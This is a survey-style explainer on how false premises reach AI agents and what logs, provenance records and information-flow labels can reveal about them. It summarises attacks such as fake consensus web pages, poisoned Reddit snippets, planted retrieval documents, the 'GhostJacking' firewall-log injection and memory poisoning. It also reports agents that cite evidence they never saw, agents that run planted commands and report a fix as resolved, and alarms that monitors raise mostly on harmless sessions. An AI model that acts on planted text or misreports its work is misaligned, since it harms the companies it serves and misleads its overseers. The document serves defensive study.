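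A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if no entries are missing. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints help verify only integrity, as state E illustrates. Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee a verdict, and the authors haven't tested the method on real cases. Their proofs also assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. The leaderboard records that Liu examined show that a log can contain actions the agent never took. The three conditions would still apply without this assumption, because dropping it only adds histories that an auditor has to rule out. But the verdict in state C would be weaker, because the link between the email and the agent comes from the agent's own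 log.

### The £48,000 payment with a second writer

Suppose the purchasing company meets all three conditions. A ledger outside the harness shows that message 7731 reached the model word for word and that the model then requested the payment. The bank's records list the same payment and no others. A finance manager read the notice and approved a payment of £48,000 to the account ending 4471, and an independent server recorded the approval. An auditor could support the claim that a person approved every payment the agent made.

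The account could still belong to a fraudster. The manager relied on the same notice as the agent, so the approval adds no independent evidence about who owns the account. According to Zhao and colleagues, even a complete set of records cannot establish what an approver understood.

*Hearsay* applied the same limit when scoring what its readers quoted from the ledger, noting that "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said". In the case of the supplier's notice, a second writer can prove what passed between the mail server, the harness, the model and the bank, and when. It can't prove that the notice was true, because that depends on who owns the account, and none of those exchanges contained that information.

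## How do false premises reach an agent, and what trace do they leave?

The purchasing agent got the false account number from an email. The number could have reached it by other routes, and each would leave a different trace in the log. The table applies to logs that include the arguments of each call, as the payment log does.

| Route | How the false number gets in | What the log shows before the payment |
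|---|---|---|
| Web page | A criminal posts it on a forum page about the supplier | a search and a web address |
| Company documents | Someone adds a false notice to the files the agent searches | a retrieval from a named data source |
| Operational data | A criminal triggers an error report saying that payments to the old account fail | a read of the error report |
| Training | The model learned it from false documents before the company ever used it | nothing |
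| Memory | The agent noted it down in an earlier run | a memory read, or nothing |

In the experiments below, the false material comes from sources other than the operator's instructions, although those can contain false statements too. Most of these experiments measured whether a planted claim changed what an agent did. Only one, on memory, measured what appears in the log. For the other routes, the trace can be inferred from how each system handles its inputs.

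### Web pages

An agent that searches the web receives a list of results. Each result has an address, a title and a short extract called a snippet, and some also include the page's text.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested what agents do when some search results are fake. They wrote false pages for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and swapped them into saved results from real Google searches. Each false page promoted a particular product or service, and an attack succeeded if the agent's answer recommended it. Across 13 models, the overall success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Some kinds of attack worked much better than others.

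| Attack | What the attacker plants | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Text that human visitors can't see, telling the agent what to recommend | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false fact | Text in the same hiding places, written as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the search extract that the page itself doesn't make | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
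| False consensus | Three pages that agree and don't cite each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | A fake authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

In a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash, the false consensus succeeded more often with more apparently separate sources, rising from 39% of the time with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page had almost no effect. A log of the false consensus would list three agreeing pages at different addresses, and nothing in the entries would show that one person wrote all three. An auditor who counts sources would therefore find the recommendation well supported.

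These rates apply once the false pages are in the results. The team assumed an attacker could get them there, which is often the hard part. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, including its own, although Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on every sampled case.

A model that did well on these questions could still do badly on others. The team asked two of the most resistant models to recommend a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, for ten tasks on the agent platform OpenClaw. With three false pages in the results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented skill all ten times and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended one, but it also dismissed the genuine platform or its skills in eight of ten cases when no false pages were present.

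Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, made a much smaller change to the pages. They saved search results for 225 consumer products and, on some pages, replaced only the main brand name with an invented one. When they altered the top three results, 12 models recommended the invented brand 13.3% to 73.8% of the time. When they altered only the top result, the models recommended it 2% to 27% of the time, and when they altered only a lower result, 1% to 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position when three false pages appeared together, so position may matter less once several pages agree.

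Models were easiest to fool where they knew few real brands. On average, they were fooled 82% of the time for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. When models were fooled, their answers also contained far more claims about popularity than when they were not, and some cited a "community discussion" that appeared on none of the altered pages. An agent's stated reasons can therefore include evidence it never received. A harness that keeps the pages would let an auditor catch the invented evidence, but the altered brand name would still look like any other.

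An attacker can plant a false premise on a page that anyone can edit, such as a Reddit thread. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations, often return to the same few pages of this kind. The researchers intercepted the search results of three open systems and added about 13 words to the snippet of one such page. In one example, 12 words added to a Reddit thread's snippet promoted Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin, Texas. The finished report called it "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

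Across 176 questions, the altered snippet reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs. The invented business appeared in 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs and in none of the others. For Co-STORM, the snippet arrived in 60.6% of runs and about half of those reports mentioned the business, so the attack worked in 30.7% of all runs. When the agents read full threads instead of snippets, the added text was at most 4% of what they read from the page, but 30% to 53% of the reports from exposed runs still mentioned the business.

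All three systems ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so stronger systems may resist better. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to pages written by users, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research.

The log of the Austin run would show an ordinary search and the address of a genuine Reddit thread. An investigator who opens that address a month later may find the comment deleted. If the attacker hid the text, a browser won't display it, and if the claim was only in the snippet, the page never contained it. The evidence survives only if the harness kept the text exactly as the agent received it, and a default log doesn't keep the text or even the address.

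### Commands and plain false statements

Indirect prompt injection is the hiding of instructions for an agent in material that it will read. Many defences look for those instructions, but a false premise may not contain any.

Chen and colleagues tested a command and a false fact in the same hiding places on the same pages. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the command worked in one of 44 cases and the false fact in eight. The other models resisted both almost completely, so this contrast rests mainly on one model. The visible attacks are stronger evidence because they relied on false facts and apparent authority, and they succeeded far more often than hidden commands did.

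The pages that Luo and Chen altered differed from the originals only in a brand name, so a filter that searches for commands would have nothing to remove. They tried four other defences:

- A prompt that told models to be sceptical made things worse for the closed-source models, which recommended the invented brand 24 percentage points more often on average.
- Two filters that looked for consensus reduced the fakes, but also suppressed 52% to 79% of legitimate recommendations.
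- Ranking the pages by credibility helped every model, but removed only about one fake in six.

Chen and colleagues tested a cautionary prompt that asked models to examine sources, compare them and watch for injected instructions. It lowered the attack's success rate for all three models, though Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the planted product 24.6% of the time. The effect of such a prompt seems to depend on its wording and on the model.

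An investigator who later finds a command to an AI agent in a supplier's web page can tell that it doesn't belong there. But a wrong account number looks like a right one, and a page that misleads by selecting true statements contains no false sentences.

### Company documents

Many companies let their agents search internal documents. Software finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

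*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add one document to the store for each question. The document first gives the accepted answer, then describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and finally cites several authorities as supporting the new answer. For the question of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the example document says that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected the error and film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

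Four small models gave the attacker's answer 61% to 91% of the time on 100 questions from each of three public test sets. The rates could be lower in a large store, because the false documents in these tests competed with only 115 to about 9,100 genuine passages, whereas the full collections hold millions.

The notice about the supplier's new bank account has the same form. It says the account number has changed, without disputing the old one. Searching the log for contradictory messages therefore wouldn't expose it, because an old record and a later notice of change are consistent. A log that keeps both documents would show an account number followed by an update, just as it would if the supplier had really moved banks.

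### Security logs and error reports

Agents that maintain computer systems read logs written by other software, and outsiders can sometimes influence what those logs contain. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack that exploits this.

The main example used Cloudflare, whose firewall blocks suspicious web requests and records them word for word. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, it works as follows:

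1. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block. The field in which a browser normally identifies itself contains text that imitates a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's domain settings.
2. The firewall blocks the request and copies the text into its log.
3. An employee asks an AI agent to review the log and fix any problems.
4. The agent treats the text as a genuine finding and "repairs" the settings, which sends the company's web traffic and email to the attacker.

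The agent then reports the issue as resolved. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, which SC Media says was running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither report gives the number of attempts, and Tenet sells protection against such attacks. The researchers also found at least 48 organisations whose setup might be vulnerable.

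The firewall's log recorded exactly the text that someone sent. The agent's own log could be just as accurate, with one entry for reading the blocked requests and another for changing the settings. The false premise, that the settings had a fault, reached the agent because the firewall's log reproduced the planted text accurately. A filter for commands might have caught that text because it also proposed a remedy, but the filter could miss a false report of a fault alone.

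A second demonstration shows how an agent's log can omit the original source of a false premise. Sentry, a service that collects software error reports, has its own AI agent, called Seer. Tenet's researchers sent Sentry a fake error report that included a malicious fix. Seer read the report and presented the fix as its own finding, and a coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the malicious code. The coding agent's log lists Seer as the source of the fix. The fake report appears only in Sentry's records, so an investigator would need both logs to trace the fix to an outside sender.

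Tenet had described an earlier version of the Sentry attack in June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the company pointed out that a developer could check whether an error came from a real crash, but the agent could not. Such a check would have to use something the sender of the error report doesn't control, such as the crashed program's own state.

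### Premises learned in training

Premises can also come from a model's training. The model learns from a vast number of documents, some of which contain false claims, and it can use those claims even when no prompt mentions them.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched copies on the true statements for comparison. A direct test checked whether each model rated the false capital as more likely than the true one. The indirect test was a game in which a simple program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, then picked the city that best fitted the answers from a list of eight. The program always used the same rule, so its choice could change only if the model's answers changed.

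After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, the program picked the false capital 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The direct test greatly overstated how often the false fact decided the outcome.

It could also miss real damage. With half as many false statements, each of the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games that one model lost to the false capital, and 12 of the 18 that the other lost. Between two truthfully trained copies, the same kind of change occurred in only about three games for the first model and one or two for the second.

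Correcting a model's facts didn't always correct its decisions. In one experiment, further training on the true statements restored the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but the model chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, no better than guessing among eight cities. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the original training had mixed false statements with true ones, the extra training restored most of the accuracy. The correction results come from a single model with three runs per condition, so they show that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is.

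The researchers also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various matters, but had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. A model trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions that prompted the claim didn't mention arson.

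Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. An auditor who searched the agent's output for 183 would therefore miss more than half of the false accounts. In a further test, passages with the correct number but the wrong description still taught the model to write that 24 people had been "arrested for arson".

If an agent used such a model to brief an official, its log might contain only a request and a reply. The log would have no entry for the Facebook posts, because the model was trained on them, perhaps a year before the run. The log would normally name the model, but that only identifies where to look. If the harness kept every input and none of them mentioned arson, an investigator could conclude that the claim came from the model itself. The log still wouldn't show whether the model had learned the claim from a document or made it up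 during the run.

### Memory

A false premise saved to an agent's memory store can outlast the document that introduced it. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) follows a planted text through this process.

The benchmark contains 155 sequences of tasks, each of which runs over several sessions. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker adds a text once, to something the agent reads in one session, and does nothing more. Five memory systems then process that session in their own ways. One keeps linked notes, for example, while another extracts separate facts. The benchmark measures four things:

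- **Insertion** is the share of runs in which the memory store contains the planted text after the session, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later sessions in which the system returns an entry that contains it.
- **Task-level reach** is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
- **Run-level reach** is the share of runs in which this happens at least once after the session with the planted text.

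The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all tasks in a sequence were of the same type. For the last column, another model had refined the planted text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Task-level reach | Run-level reach | Run-level reach, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
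| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

The memory systems often stored planted text that did not influence the agent. Graphiti almost always stored the text but returned it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run, its store held the text word for word, but the facts it returned to the agent left it out, so an investigator who searched the store would find a planted text that never reached the agent in that query. When a system returned the text, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or 14% for Mem0. A log showing that a system returned a poisoned memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent relied on it.

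The planted text also spread. An agent that acts on a planted memory may record what it did, and that record becomes a new memory with the same content. With the refined text, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included entries that A-MEM had written or rewritten in later sessions, up from 40% with the original wording. Deleting the first false note would not remove these copies. The researchers suggest that several matching memories may also make a false instruction look like an established practice.

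The effect was weaker in ordinary use. In sequences that mixed task types and began with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation already in memory, the refined text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It still affected 45% of runs at least once with Memora, but none with Letta.

The planted texts were instructions, so the rates might differ for false statements of fact. Still, the paper's opening example is an email that misrepresents the user's wishes by saying that outgoing invoices should go to a certain address. Once a memory system stores this as a preference, it becomes a false premise about what the user wants.

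In the payment example, suppose the agent reads the supplier's notice in March and saves a note that supplier 212 now uses the account ending 4471. It pays the next invoice in June. The June log might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Action | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:41 | check limit | £48,000, within limit |
| 2 | 10:02:44 | send payment | £48,000 to account ending 4471, accepted |

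The notice is now in a different log, from three months earlier. The note isn't in the June log either, because in this version the harness looks up relevant memories before the run begins and adds them to the request. The agent makes no tool call to fetch the note, so there is none to record. MemoryDojo's agents receive their memories in the same way.

### Whether the log shows a memory read

Leong (2026) examines this difference in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. Leong uses "retrieval observability" to mean whether an agent's access to memory produces a logged tool call. In an observable design, the agent calls a memory tool, and the call appears in the log. In an implicit design, the harness supplies the memory without a tool call, as in the June payment.

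The attacks in the study plant false information in an agent's memory to make it send data to an attacker. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, and the agent can reach memory only through a tool, the agent has to look up the address before it can send the data. A successful attack must then leave a trace of a memory read followed by a send. Leong found this pattern in all 289 successful attacks that met these conditions. Leong acknowledges that the result nearly follows from the conditions alone, but the experiment confirms that the systems behaved as designed.

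The pattern did not appear when the harness supplied the memory. In one comparison with GPT-4.1, it appeared in 80 of 80 successful attacks under the observable design and in none of 141 under the implicit one. Those 141 attacks came from only nine groups of related scenarios, so the true rate under the implicit design could be as high as about 30%.

#### Why ordinary sessions look the same

A company using the observable design can't distinguish poisoned memories from sound ones by raising an alarm whenever a memory read comes before a send, because agents often do this for good reasons. For example, when a user asks an agent to email some minutes to the accountant, the agent looks up the accountant's address in memory and sends them. If someone has replaced that address, the agent makes the same two calls in the same order, and the sessions differ only in whose address the memory contains.

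In Leong's tests, which covered 13 models and 4,160 trials, the alarm went off in 24.7% to 57.6% of ordinary sessions. It went off in every ordinary session where the agent consulted memory before sending, since that is all it detects. The pattern was also almost unrelated to whether attacks worked. Some models that never fell for an attack still produced it in every session.

#### What an alarm is worth

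The predictive value of an alarm is the probability that a session with an alarm is really under attack. It depends on how common attacks are:

predictive value = (*a* × *d*) / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of sessions under attack, *d* is the share of attacked sessions that set off the alarm, and *f* is the share of ordinary sessions that set it off. Leong puts the predictive value at 3.85% or less when 1% of sessions are under attack. A detection rate *d* of about 98% reproduces the 3.85% figure, and the table applies that rate to 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are under attack.

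| | Lowest false-positive rate (24.7%) | Highest false-positive rate (57.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in attacked sessions | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Alarms in ordinary sessions | 2,445 of 9,900 | 5,702 of 9,900 |
| Total alarms | 2,543 | 5,800 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3.85% | 1.7% |

Even in the better case, staff would investigate about 25 harmless sessions for every attack they found. An alarm still raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 99 to about 4 to 99. Its likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.247, or about 4, far below the phone call's 47.5 in the payment example. For an alarm to be right half the time, attackers would have to target about one session in five, or the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

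A session without an alarm is more informative under the observable design. On the same figures, only 2 of the 7,457 such sessions would be under attack, or about 0.03%. Under the implicit design, the absence of an alarm is not informative, because neither a poisoned memory nor a sound one produces the pattern.

An outside address is weak evidence of an attack, because agents that deal with customers and suppliers routinely write to outsiders. Leong tried a rule based on details of the recipient, and it flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses. Requiring both the memory pattern and a suspicious recipient still flagged 45%.

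#### What Leong withdrew

The current version of the paper reverses an earlier one, which had recommended the memory pattern as a first filter before a check on the recipient. Leong now concludes that the pattern is a precondition of these attacks and can't serve as a detector. Leong made several other corrections:

- The earlier version claimed to have met a target, set before the experiments, of showing that exceptions to the pattern occur in at most 10% of successful attacks. There were no exceptions, but the scenarios were too closely related to establish that limit.
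- Leong withdrew a test of how well a trained detector carried over to leading models, because the result could not be reproduced.
- Leong had thought that agents chose not to consult memory when the same information was already in the prompt. In a follow-up, GPT-4.1 retrieved the planted information in 108 of 108 trials when the memory store contained it and in 0 of 108 when it didn't. The agents had been looking all along, and the earlier store had nothing for them to find.
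- The trained detector had seemed highly accurate, but a simple table of the 22 patterns in its data did equally well. On patterns it hadn't seen, the detector was no better than always guessing the more common answer.

The false-positive results still hold after these corrections. The evidence on implicit designs is weaker, because Leong kept the planted information out of the searchable store in all those tests. The tests show that an attack can succeed without a logged memory read, but not how often real attacks would go unnoticed.

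The limit also applies only to monitors that rely on the agent's tool calls. A monitor that reads the memories has more evidence, and an implicit attack may leave other traces, such as the earlier call that saved the false note. The harness can also log its own lookups. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate entries for retrieval and memory operations, so the June log could include a line showing that the harness fetched a note about supplier 212. By default that line would omit the note's text. An investigator would need the text and a link to message 7731 to find out that the account number came from an unverified email in March.

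## What can data provenance show about a premise?

The June payment went to an account number that the agent had copied from an email in March. Data provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from and what later came from it. With such a record, the company could trace the payment back to that email, message 7731, find every other decision that drew on it, and work out which of those decisions would still be justified without it.

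### A graph of sources, steps and results

In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV, a general model for such histories. It describes a history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with content, such as a message or a note. An activity is a step that takes some time, such as a tool call. An agent is the person, company or program responsible for a step, so the word is broader in PROV than elsewhere in this subject.

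*From Agent Traces to Trust* maps the runs of AI agents onto these terms. In the payment example, the graph would contain these links:

| Item or step | Relation in PROV | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Memory write in March | used | message 7731 |
| Note about supplier 212 | wasGeneratedBy | memory write in March |
| Note about supplier 212 | wasDerivedFrom | message 7731 |
| Payment step in June | used | note about supplier 212 |
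| Payment order | wasGeneratedBy | payment step in June |
| Payment order | wasDerivedFrom | note about supplier 212 |

An investigator who follows the links back from the payment order reaches the note and then message 7731, where the links end. The message existed before the run, so the graph contains no step that produced it and would be the same whether a clerk or a criminal wrote it.

The company can also follow the links in the other direction. If the supplier reports the fraud, the company can start from message 7731 and list everything that came from it. The list would include the copies that some memory systems write in later sessions, provided the system recorded where each copy came from.

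### Which sources a conclusion needs

A graph can show that two sources contributed to a conclusion without showing whether the conclusion needed both. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) solves this problem for database queries by giving each input a variable and each result a polynomial. Multiplication means that a derivation used the inputs together, and addition means that there were alternative derivations. The rules of school algebra apply, except that there is no subtraction.

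In their example, two results of a query both draw on inputs *r* and *s*, so a plain list of sources can't tell them apart. The polynomials can:

- The first result has the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs*. The query can derive it in three ways, two of which use *r* twice and one of which uses *r* and *s*.
- The second result has the polynomial 2*s*² + *rs*.

Setting *r* to 0 shows what happens if *r* turns out to be unreliable. The first polynomial becomes 0, so nothing supports its result. The second becomes 2*s*², so its result is still supported. Green and colleagues developed the method for a system in which organisations share data, and wanted to use it to decide which results to trust and to remove the consequences of deleted data.

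The same method can be applied by hand to an agent's premise. Suppose the purchasing agent receives an invoice from Alder Metals, a fictional company that isn't on its supplier list. It decides to pay because it concludes that Alder Metals is the new name of supplier 212. It has three sources:

- *s*1 is the supplier's contract, which gives its company number.
- *s*2 is an article in a trade magazine, which says that the company with that number is now called Alder Metals.
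- *s*3 is a story on a news site, which gives both the supplier's old name and its new one.

The contract and the magazine article establish the change of name only in combination, while the news story does so alone. The provenance of the conclusion is therefore:

*s*1·*s*2 + *s*3

If the news site withdraws its story, the company sets *s*3 to 0 and sees what remains.

| Source withdrawn | Calculation | What the conclusion now rests on |
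|---|---|---|
| *s*3, the news story | *s*1·*s*2 + 0 = *s*1·*s*2 | the contract and the magazine article together |
| *s*2, the magazine article | *s*1·0 + *s*3 = *s*3 | the news story |
| *s*1, the contract | 0·*s*2 + *s*3 = *s*3 | the news story |
| *s*2 and *s*3 | *s*1·0 + 0 = 0 | nothing |

If any one source is removed, the remaining sources still lead to the conclusion. But they could also be wrong, and the agent might not have reached the same conclusion from them alone.

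### When two sources copy a third

Now suppose the magazine and the news site both copied one press release, *p*. Replacing *s*2 and *s*3 with *p* gives:

*s*1·*p* + *p*

The polynomial *s*1·*p* + *p* still looks like two derivations, and setting every variable to 1 still gives a count of 2. But anyone who accepts the press release already has the conclusion, so the contract adds no support. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes absorptive polynomials, which drop any term that only adds requirements to another term, so *s*1·*p* + *p* reduces to *p*. If the press release is forged, the conclusion has no support, even though it seemed able to survive the loss of either article.

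A source that copies from another can still add support of its own. If the news site's reporter also looked up the change of name in the official company register, *q*, then the story's provenance is *p* + *q*. The full polynomial becomes *s*1·*p* + *p* + *q*, which reduces to *p* + *q*, so the conclusion would still have support without the press release.

The algebra can't show that two articles share an origin. If the harness records only the pages that the agent fetched, the polynomial stays at *s*1·*s*2 + *s*3. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, one can establish that one text came from another by comparing their contents or by relying on a statement of where the content came from. Either method might reveal an honest reprint, but both are of little use against Chen and colleagues' false consensus attack, whose three pages don't cite each other. Each page would get its own variable,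 and the recommendation would appear to have three separate derivations. An auditor therefore has to check whether the sources share an origin before judging how much weight their agreement deserves.

The method has a limit even within databases. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which explores using provenance polynomials to express data policies for AI agents, notes that they have no generally accepted form for some operations, including difference. A rule such as "pay unless there is a fraud warning on file" is a difference because it depends on the warning being absent. Withdrawing the source of the warning can therefore create a reason to pay, which can't happen in the polynomials above.

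The problem is bigger with a language model because, unlike a database query, it doesn't specify how its inputs are combined. When a model reads a contract and two articles, there is no record of whether its conclusion depended on them together or separately. The polynomial for Alder Metals came from reading the three sources and working out what follows from them. It describes how the sources support the conclusion, which may differ from how the agent reached it.

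### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* separates these two matters by defining nine relations between the items and steps of a run, each with its own test.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | a step received an item | the payment step received the note | read the log |
| Generate | a step produced an item | the memory write produced the note | read the log |
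| Update | a new version replaced an old one in the same place | 4471 replaced the old account number | read the log, if the store tracks versions |
| Derive | one item's content came from another's | the note repeats the number in the notice | compare the contents |
| Trigger | something caused a step to happen at all | the notice prompted the change to the supplier's record | remove it and run again, unless the harness launched the step itself |
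| Depend on | something shaped how a step ran | the money went to 4471 because of the note | change it and run again, or track the flow of information |
| Support | one item, taken as given, justifies a claim or step | the notice says that the supplier now uses 4471 | judge the contents |
| Contradict | two items can't both be true | two messages name different accounts as the only one | judge the contents |
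| Invalidate | later evidence with at least equal authority makes an item unusable | the bank reports the fraud, so the note is no longer a basis for payment | judge the contents, dates and authority |

The relations that describe influence are Trigger and Depend on. For example, a vague email that says the supplier is "reviewing its banking arrangements" might influence an agent's decision to change the account without supporting that decision.

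Under the definition of support, the source is "taken as given", whether or not it is true. The forged notice states that the supplier now uses the account ending 4471. Anyone who accepts the notice has good reason to accept that claim, so the forged notice supports it as well as a genuine one would. A correct support link shows that a claim follows from its source, but the source may still be false.

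Support links can also be incorrect. No log contains them, so a person or a model has to judge each one, and two careful judges may disagree about how strong the evidence must be. The survey notes that one run can have several defensible graphs, so scoring a system against a single correct graph would partly measure how well the annotators agreed. An agent's own citations are even less reliable, because the agent may cite a page that doesn't support its claim or omit one that does.

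Even a record of every word that a model processed wouldn't show which words changed its decision or whether they justified it. The survey recommends that designers log each step and spend the rest of their budget on the means to rerun an agent with altered inputs and on a fixed procedure for judging support.

Researchers also lack a way to test the whole chain. The survey catalogues 25 benchmark entries and finds none that follows evidence through tools, memory and intermediate claims to the final action and any later repair. Citation benchmarks label whether a source supports a claim, while security benchmarks label the influence of untrusted text on tool calls. None labels more than two of the nine relations, and none scores whether a system can repair the damage once it finds a bad source. No independent second grader checked the survey's selection and grading of benchmarks, so it may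 have missed or misjudged some.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control avoids the question of which inputs mattered by assuming that all of them did. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a system from Microsoft that attaches labels to everything an agent handles. In its simplest form, a label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made from a mixture of the two is untrusted. In the payment example, it would work like this:

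1. The harness labels message 7731 untrusted because it came from outside the company.
2. The model reads the message. The harness now treats the whole conversation as untrusted, along with everything the model writes next.
3. The agent saves a note about the new account, and the note inherits the label.
4. In June, the harness adds the note to the conversation, which becomes untrusted again.
5. The agent requests the payment. The policy allows payments only when the request and its details are trusted, so the harness blocks it or asks a person.

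This would have held the £48,000 payment until someone approved it. Unlike a filter that searches for hidden commands, it would not have needed to detect anything suspicious in the notice.

A second policy protects secrets. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another. A summary of both can go only to Ben and Cara.

Fides hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work, because otherwise one outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted and the agent could do little after opening its inbox. The planning model receives only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, read the hidden text and answer in a fixed format. Fides can then apply different rules to each part of a tool call, such as requiring a trusted recipient for an email but allowing untrusted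 text in the body.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. It writes its plans in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call against the origin of the call's data (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return during the run. Fides can open a placeholder when necessary, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted.

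Labels can also carry more detail. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels that record which sources, such as a particular website, influenced a piece of data. A label that identified message 7731 would be more useful to an investigator than the label "untrusted" alone.

### Security and usefulness

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Fides stopped every attack in the benchmark when its policies were switched on. Without the policies, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides, so hiding text from the model was not enough by itself.

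Agents with labels finish fewer tasks unaided. Kolluri and colleagues cite a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo in earlier work, but they argue that the comparison is unfair because an agent without labels should ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas one with labels has to ask only when an action fails a policy check. They compared four designs on that basis, including their own system, Prudentia. It tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. The table shows results with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

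| Design | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 16 to 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

On WASP, a second benchmark with imitation Reddit and GitLab sites, attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the agent's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Paying a supplier's new account is harder, because the agent has to get the account number from somewhere.

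The AgentDojo results are also based on the assumption that a person who reviews a blocked action will recognise an attack and refuse. This is more plausible for an email that orders the agent to send files to a stranger than for a convincing fake notice of new bank details. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see many approval requests start to grant them without much thought. They suggest showing reviewers where the data came from, so that a finance manager would see that the account number came from an outside email.

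Prudentia also lets a user endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if a finance manager endorsed message 7731, the harness would treat the criminal's account number as trusted from then on.

False statements can also get through without breaking a policy. Fides treats an answer to the user as harmless by default, so it wouldn't stop an agent from recommending a restaurant that doesn't exist. It can allow untrusted text in the body of an email, where a false figure could mislead a colleague or another agent. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes checking the origin of each detail in a tool call, but acknowledges that this approach has the same gap when a permitted field contains harmful content.

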